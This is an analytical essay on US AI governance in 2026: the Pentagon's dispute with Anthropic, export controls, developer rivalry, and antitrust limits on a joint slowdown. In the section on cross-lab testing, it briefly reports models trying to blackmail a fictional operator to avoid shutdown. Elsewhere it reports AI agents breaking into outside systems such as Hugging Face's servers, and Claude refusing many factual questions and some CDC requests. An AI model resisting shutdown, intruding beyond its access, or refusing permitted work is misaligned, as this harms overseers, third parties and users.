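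The largest companies depend on the mission much less than these terms suggest. Wilkinson reports that the department offered $293 million in its main competition for project teams, an average of about $1 million per project if all 297 projects shared the full amount. In October 2026, 11 companies promised the mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. The companies could withdraw these gifts, so the government depends on them for part of its computing power.

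University groups and small companies are in a weaker position because they may need the department's data, computers and other grants. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office has diverted research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Whether or not it has, a single office that funds both the mission and much of American physics can put pressure on a laboratory through either budget.

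### Making performers more independent

Several changes would reduce the chance that a funder could silence everyone. Each gives up something that makes a funded programme attractive.

| Feature | What it would prevent | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on how much of a performer's income comes from the programme | Threats to close the performer | Universities and new companies might not qualify |
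| Several years' money paid in advance to an independent trustee | Sudden freezes | The agency could not easily drop a failing project |
| Termination only for listed reasons, with quick review by a court | Punishment for criticism | Delay when a project is dangerous |
| Performers' own copies of weights, and computers outside the agency's control | A shutdown through the shared platform | More places for thieves to attack, and duplicate equipment |
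| An outside panel to review lost clearances | Removal of individual critics | Slower action against a real spy |
| Money from states, philanthropists or allied governments | Pressure from one president | More disputes over goals, and secrets in more hands |

Advance funding would have helped the universities most, because the freezes hurt them long before a court could rule. But it would also weaken one of DARPA's main strengths, a manager's power to stop a project that is not working. A trustee could keep that power for technical failures if outside experts judged whether a project had failed, though the experts would still need protection from the agency that appointed them.

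The conflict over termination is more serious for AI than for most research because the agency would need to stop work immediately if a performer's model began breaking into outside computers. A contract could let the agency halt work in an emergency for perhaps two weeks and require a judge's approval to extend the halt. A faction could still misuse those two weeks, but it could not use repeated halts to cut off a performer's funding without giving evidence to a court.

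Requiring most performers to have other income would probably reduce their number, because only established companies could meet the requirement. It could still be worthwhile, since two performers that the funder cannot silence may be as valuable as five that it can silence.

Government funding is therefore safest as an addition to private development. If it replaced private developers, or made them dependent on federal money, the country would lose the organisations most able to speak out when every funded performer was afraid to. Keeping private developers outside the programme means accepting that no public agency sets their goals. The Defense Production Act would still apply to them, so Congress would also have to define what a president may order an AI company to do.

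## When one developer refuses the executive: Anthropic and the US government in 2026

In 2026 the US government pressured Anthropic, first as its customer and then, separately, as its regulator. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the company's Claude models for anything the law allowed, but Anthropic insisted on two limits. The department then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and two courts have disagreed about whether the department was entitled to do so. In June, during that dispute, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

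### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

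Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive hacking operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its target without a human decision. Both banned uses could help an executive trying to seize power.

Anthropic opposed using Claude in autonomous weapons, arguing that it was not yet reliable enough. That argument would stop applying as models improved, so the company's ban was not a permanent barrier to a robot army loyal to one person. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

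In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

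Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both indispensable and a danger to national security.

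Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for payroll.

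The official justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The department's rules require the under secretary for intelligence to make that assessment, which would have kept it separate from the contract talks, but Michael was the department's negotiator in those talks. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement.

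### The department's case

Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces within limits set by Congress and the courts. If a supplier such as Anthropic can forbid a lawful mission, part of a military decision passes to someone like Amodei, whom the public did not elect and cannot remove. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a "veto power" over operations. Spencer Ackerman, who is on the opposite side of politics and wants to nationalise the AI companies, makes much the same complaint about their owners.

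The department also argued that commanders need to know whether a tool will work. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives weight to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude itself, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

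Two other incidents worried the department. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software suppliers. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. But a commander who had heard about the conversation might reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic would object to the next operation.

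In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

This is a good argument for changing suppliers, which everyone agreed the department had a right to do, but it does much less to justify the other measures. Banning Claude at the Treasury does not make a weapon more dependable, and neither does a boycott by contractors doing unrelated work. The argument also assumes that the law limits the executive sufficiently. Government lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and they often do so in secret on military and intelligence questions, so a promise to stay within the law gives least protection against an executive that interprets the law to suit itself.

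### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its views. It sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress requires disputes under one of them to go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the other case. She suspended all the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

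Lin drew much of the evidence of punishment from the government's own words. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had denounced its arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his assessment that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

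The government's technical case against Anthropic changed during the lawsuit. In March, Michael told the court that the company might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, or see what users asked it. The government did not rebut this evidence. It then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it.

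That fear is reasonable in general, because the department's own testing might miss a hidden loyalty. But it applies equally to every supplier of closed models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only objection specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and gone beyond the statute. She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded the president's own powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. The Supreme Court's 1996 *Umbehr* decision gives the government some latitude over its contractors' speech. Lin thought it did not apply because a government that tells private companies whom to trade with is no longer acting as a customer, and she added that Anthropic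 would have won under that test too.

The order did not require the department to use Claude. Even if Anthropic had won completely in court, the ruling would have protected it from punishment, but its refusal would not have affected what the military did with AI.

### Why the two courts disagreed

In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation before it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime military procurement. On 25 September, they ruled 2–1 against Anthropic.

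| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
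| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because it had prompt notice and could contest the decision |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Anthropic argued that the 2018 act was about hostile states and others acting in bad faith. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they read "manipulate" as merely to operate or control skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to grant something. On that reading, Anthropic's conduct mattered regardless of its motive.

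Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with subversion through deception and that the act did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce terms that the department found unreasonably restrictive would count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, agrees with her. Frazier (2026) also agrees, and in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

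The two courts interpreted the same events differently on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The majority noted that the department had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only after the talks failed. Lin noted that Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, that nobody in the government had mentioned a designation until the dispute reached the newspapers, and that the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement.

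The timing cannot settle the question, because that statement both refused the contract term and publicly criticised the department. Hegseth had tied the designation to the contract term two days earlier, which supports the majority's view. The breadth of the penalties supports Lin's, because a disagreement over a defence contract does not explain why the agency that regulates housing finance should stop using Claude. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own supply chain, and only Lin was reviewing Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott.

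The majority's reading could also undermine Cotra's proposal that developers train their models to obey the law. If limits trained into a model can make it a supply chain risk regardless of the developer's motive, the department could exclude a law-abiding model whenever it thought the developer interpreted the law too strictly. Developers that wanted military work would then have a reason to leave such limits out.

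On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Until the court acts, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, but Lin's order blocks the wider ban and the boycott.

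### What the rivals did

Anthropic's competitors took the work. xAI had agreed to any lawful use on classified systems a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI accepted all lawful purposes, but the terms ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. OpenAI would run the models on cloud servers with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff. After criticism, OpenAI and the government added an explicit ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans. In April, press reports said Google had also agreed to any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly stated that the models were not intended for the two disputed uses without proper human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto the government's decisions.

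OpenAI's written limits closely resemble Anthropic's, and the main difference is who can change them. OpenAI's rule applies only where policy requires human control, so it weakens whenever the department relaxes that policy. Anthropic's ban would have stayed until Anthropic agreed to lift it. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had a competitor's motive for saying so, but his criticism would be correct if the executive could rewrite the policy a safeguard depended on.

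OpenAI's technical safeguards could also block a request, so the department seems to have accepted from OpenAI something close to what it had called a veto in Anthropic's case. Retaliation against Anthropic, which Lin found, would explain the difference. It would also be explained by OpenAI's willingness, which Anthropic did not share, to concede the general principle that the department decides how to use what it buys.

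OpenAI said publicly that the department should not have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but it kept its contract. Neither OpenAI nor Google filed its own brief in the D.C. Circuit, but employees of both companies filed one for Anthropic in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. Trade associations whose members feared the same treatment filed a joint brief in the D.C. Circuit (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). In all, 15 outside briefs there supported Anthropic, from groups that included former judges, retired officers and Catholic theologians, and one supported the department.

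Cotton-Barratt had expected strong developers to punish bad behaviour by their rivals. In this case, if Lin is right, the government behaved badly. Anthropic's rivals criticised the government's actions but did not give up any business to stop them. The rivals' employees and trade associations had less to lose and did more to oppose them.

### What having several suppliers changed

The department could enforce its demand because three of the four contractors did not refuse, but replacing Anthropic still took months. Hegseth called the company a threat to national security but ordered it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. By September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and the department said it aimed to have several models.

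Anthropic's leverage therefore lasted about half a year and shrank throughout. The next developer to refuse will probably have less, because the department has now practised replacing a supplier and has several others in place. An army is sensible to avoid depending on one company, but doing so also makes each company's moral objections less of an obstacle.

If there had been only one frontier developer, the department would have had no replacement. Hegseth would have had to give way, go without a frontier model, or carry out his other threat to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. Because there were rivals, the department could easily exclude Anthropic and did not need to compel it. This was better for Anthropic's staff, who did not have to build something they objected to, but it makes little difference to an American worried about mass surveillance which company's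 model the government uses.

Anthropic's refusal was more effective at informing the public. It made the department's demand front-page news, and the lawsuits forced the government to disclose the thin basis for its decision. One dissenting developer was enough for this. Within a single project, the same disagreement could have been settled in private by replacing whoever objected.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. Its contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. But the company told the court that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the contract's annual value. More than 100 business customers asked what the designation meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug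 Administration. The government was able to threaten the commercial income that made Anthropic independent because many of Anthropic's customers also sold to the government.

The California court removed most of that threat 27 days after Trump's order, while Harvard waited five months for its ruling. The government later argued that Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring showed it had suffered little harm. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer with a large commercial business and quick access to a court can survive a president's anger, but not that the business would have been enough without the court.

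Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public during the dispute, and that the company says the designation damaged its reputation and cost it billions of dollars in business. Other chief executives will have noticed the harm that came from refusing, even though Anthropic could withstand it.

### The export-control directive of 12 June

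On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, one of which was Claude Fable 5. It did not need to be Anthropic's customer to do this. It apparently feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. A company that sells over the internet seldom knows its users' nationalities, so the surest way to obey such an order is to cut everyone off. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users the same day and restored them only after the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

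Export controls of this kind normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive restrict exports of goods, software and technology for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Under the Commerce Department's rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so an order can restrict access based on people's nationality as well as their location.

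The government can quickly impose such a control on a single company. In 2022, for example, it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell its most advanced chips to China. Congress also exempted decisions under the 2018 export act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. Several of Anthropic's successful claims in California relied on that law. A developer challenging an export control would have to rely mainly on the Constitution, or argue that the government had plainly exceeded its powers.

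Anthropic might have had such an argument, because its customers never receive the weights. The Commerce Department has previously advised cloud companies that letting a foreign customer use software on a remote server does not in itself export the software. But a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 18 days the controls lasted, and once the government lifted them, little was left for a judge to decide.

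| What the executive did | Who lost access to Claude | How long it lasted | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded Anthropic from the department's supply chain | The department, and contractors working for it | In force since March under the 2018 procurement act | So far, only the time needed to switch |
| Ordered a government-wide ban and a contractor boycott | Federal agencies, and potentially any company that sold to the military | 27 days | A court injunction |
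| Imposed an export control | Every user of two models | 18 days | The government's own decision to lift it |

The order that stopped Anthropic from selling had the widest immediate effect on users of any of the measures, and no court reviewed it. Anthropic's commercial income had helped it resist the department but did not protect it from this order. But because other developers' models remained available, the government could not have used the order alone to give itself exclusive access to the best AI.

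The government could use the same method against several developers, however. Sending letters to five companies takes little more work than sending one, and a president who controlled the licensing office could grant exceptions to whichever developer cooperated. Because all American developers are exposed to this method, several could fail as checks at once.

People who worry most about misuse may find the speed reassuring. If officials had discovered a real way to turn a public model into a hacking tool, responding within a day would have been far better than spending five months in court. Congress could preserve that speed and remove most of the opportunity for abuse by requiring officials to show a judge their evidence within a week or two of any such order.

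## Whether rivalry has constrained any single US developer

When the government punished Anthropic, its competitors criticised the punishment but took over Anthropic's military work. Developers may still be better at restraining each other than at restraining a president. American companies have competed to build advanced AI for about a decade, long enough to ask what their competition has prevented.

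### Why the founders wanted rivals

OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from controlling advanced AI. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory, in 2014. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later Altman proposed a laboratory that would use the first general AI for "individual empowerment", and said that distributing the technology seemed safest. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". These emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

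Within two years, the founders also feared each other. In September 2017, during talks about creating a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He said the proposed terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. They had all feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could become a dictator, and Sutskever saw no sense in giving Musk the same opportunity. Musk's co-founders denied him control without any competitor's help, and he left the board in February 2018.

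Distrust also led to the next two companies. Dario Amodei and several colleagues lost confidence in how OpenAI's leaders would handle safety, left at the end of 2020, and founded Anthropic. Musk complained that OpenAI had become secretive, profit-seeking and effectively controlled by Microsoft, and incorporated xAI in March 2023. That month he also signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

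The founding of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, made AI development less concentrated and probably faster. Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, largely from the public until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google then declared an internal emergency, released a competing chatbot within four months and merged its two AI laboratories, so competition from OpenAI also led to some concentration within Google. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after the race had begun.

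### Market share and prices

Competition has kept any one company from dominating sales. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, but OpenAI's price cuts also suggest strong competition. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure use. By May 2024 it charged $5 for a better model.

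Cheaper computing explains part of that fall, and competition did not lower all prices equally fast. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for its largest model from March 2024 until November 2025, when it cut the price to $5.

Competition has limited each developer's power as well as its profit margins, because a company with a quarter of the market cannot dictate terms to the whole economy. But it has not kept the companies small. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Customers have also had little influence on conduct they cannot see, such as decisions about who may use an unreleased model.

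### Staff who leave, or threaten to

California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher who objects to one developer's conduct can usually move to another. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic within weeks, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. Joining a rival protected the critics' careers but left OpenAI with fewer critics on its staff, and OpenAI dissolved Leike's team.

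Staff have more influence when they act together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military programme to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors took over the work, so the military still got its software. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, citing global competition over AI.

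OpenAI's board crisis shows that staff mobility can also protect a leader. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said it would hire him and offered jobs to his staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. The directors also asked Amodei about combining OpenAI with Anthropic, but the companies did not merge. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

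The employees had reasons to support Altman. The board had barely explained its decision, and many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that the board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of a dispute over product safety, and that his conduct had not required dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, maintained that he had repeatedly withheld information from the board.

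Whoever was right, the board was the only body inside OpenAI that could remove its chief executive. It failed to keep Altman out because the staff could credibly threaten to leave for another employer. If most of the staff had sided with the directors, the same threat could have kept him out. Being able to leave gives power to whichever leader or cause most employees support, and dissenters are usually a minority.

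### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is a more recent test of whether rivals protect dissenters. By 2 October 2026 the press was reporting that OpenAI had dismissed them after an internal investigation, and that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

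Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what they had shared.

The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's servers in July. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the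 three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality policy while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a policy more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the material, the policy and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

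Other developers could offer the three work, but could not restore their access to OpenAI's models or their influence on its decisions. The effect on those who stayed may matter more. A researcher who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with METR or another company may share less, even where the rules allow it.

Some dissenters keep their jobs. In early September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

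### Rivals testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning terrorist attacks. But OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most of the tests. In these tests, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

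The exercise made faults in both companies' products public, and it gave each company an expert critic with a reason to look hard. It is harder to show that the exercise changed anything. OpenAI said its next model, GPT-5, did better on several of the weaknesses, but it had released GPT-5 before the results came out.

The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models also could not have revealed much about exclusive access or hidden loyalties, since neither company gave the other its training data or unreleased models. Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the companies tested only models already on sale. Both companies took part by choice. In the month they published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's engineers of breaking the terms of service, though it promised to keep access open for safety tests.

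### Criticism, disclosure and lawsuits

Criticism from a competitor is easy to dismiss as marketing. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots, and OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT the next day.

Journalists and former employees have done more than rivals to constrain OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened, in its exit agreements, to take shares from former employees who criticised it. OpenAI then dropped the terms, which probably made it easier for later critics to speak. On 29 September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

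Disclosure by one developer may encourage others. After OpenAI reported the July break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But a developer that discloses incidents may still resist compulsory scrutiny. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states, including Massachusetts, that would require outside audits.

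In the most important lawsuit between developers, Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. The suit produced the founders' emails, which no competitor could have obtained by testing a model. In March 2025 a judge refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case continued. Two months later, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the non-profit's control. The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for this limit on the power of OpenAI's leaders because they had the legal power to stop the conversion, but Musk's suit helped by adding publicity and legal risk.

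### Calls to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies thought that rivalry was preventing restraint. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). He wanted government to hold the tools for slowing development and to decide whether to use them. That would avoid leaving the pace of AI to a few chief executives, but it would give the executive branch the power to halt every developer.

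Competitive pressure has not prevented every unilateral pause. OpenAI stopped some of its training after the July break-in and again in late September, after another escape. But each pause followed an emergency, and neither was meant to last until the rest of the field had solved the problem.

In September chief executives took up the argument that employees had been making. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote early in the month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 12 September Amodei published a plan for slowing development. He asked the government to mediate talks among companies, or at least to permit them through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). Altman, Musk and Hassabis voiced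 agreement the same day.

Amodei also wanted frontier developers to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). This would do more to guard against capture than anything else in the plan, because evaluators inside a company could see models that it never sells. The three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep this promise.

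Others rejected a slowdown. Nvidia's Jensen Huang advised running "as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States could not pause because China would not. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reported that Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen.

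### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn some kinds outright ("per se"), including agreements to limit output. A joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might condemn it without considering the reasons for it.

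Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat catastrophic risks to the public differently, but a company's lawyers would have to warn of years in court and damages of triple the plaintiffs' losses.

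The legal risk depends heavily on how companies arrange a pause. The first three rows of the table follow Felstead's analysis of a proposal under which a failed safety test would trigger a pause.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test would hold back the others |
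| Developers promise each other to pause | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| A law orders developers to stop at a set danger threshold | Very low, because they would be obeying the law |
| Developers jointly ask the government for such a law | Very low, because the courts protect joint petitions |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Voluntary pauses avoid the legal problem but leave each company free to carry on if its rivals do.

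Four subscribers tested these limits within a week of Amodei's essay by suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a California federal court on 18 September. They claim that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

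*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and contains no internal documents. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Executives who merely express the same opinion have not made an agreement, so the case may depend on what that work involved.

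Officials and critics of the industry suspected a different motive. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that new regulations would create barriers to entry, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that also wanted an antitrust exemption (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

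Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed official guidance. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can easily withdraw it when it becomes outdated. Easy withdrawal is a drawback for a check on the executive, because an administration could also withdraw guidance from companies that had displeased it.

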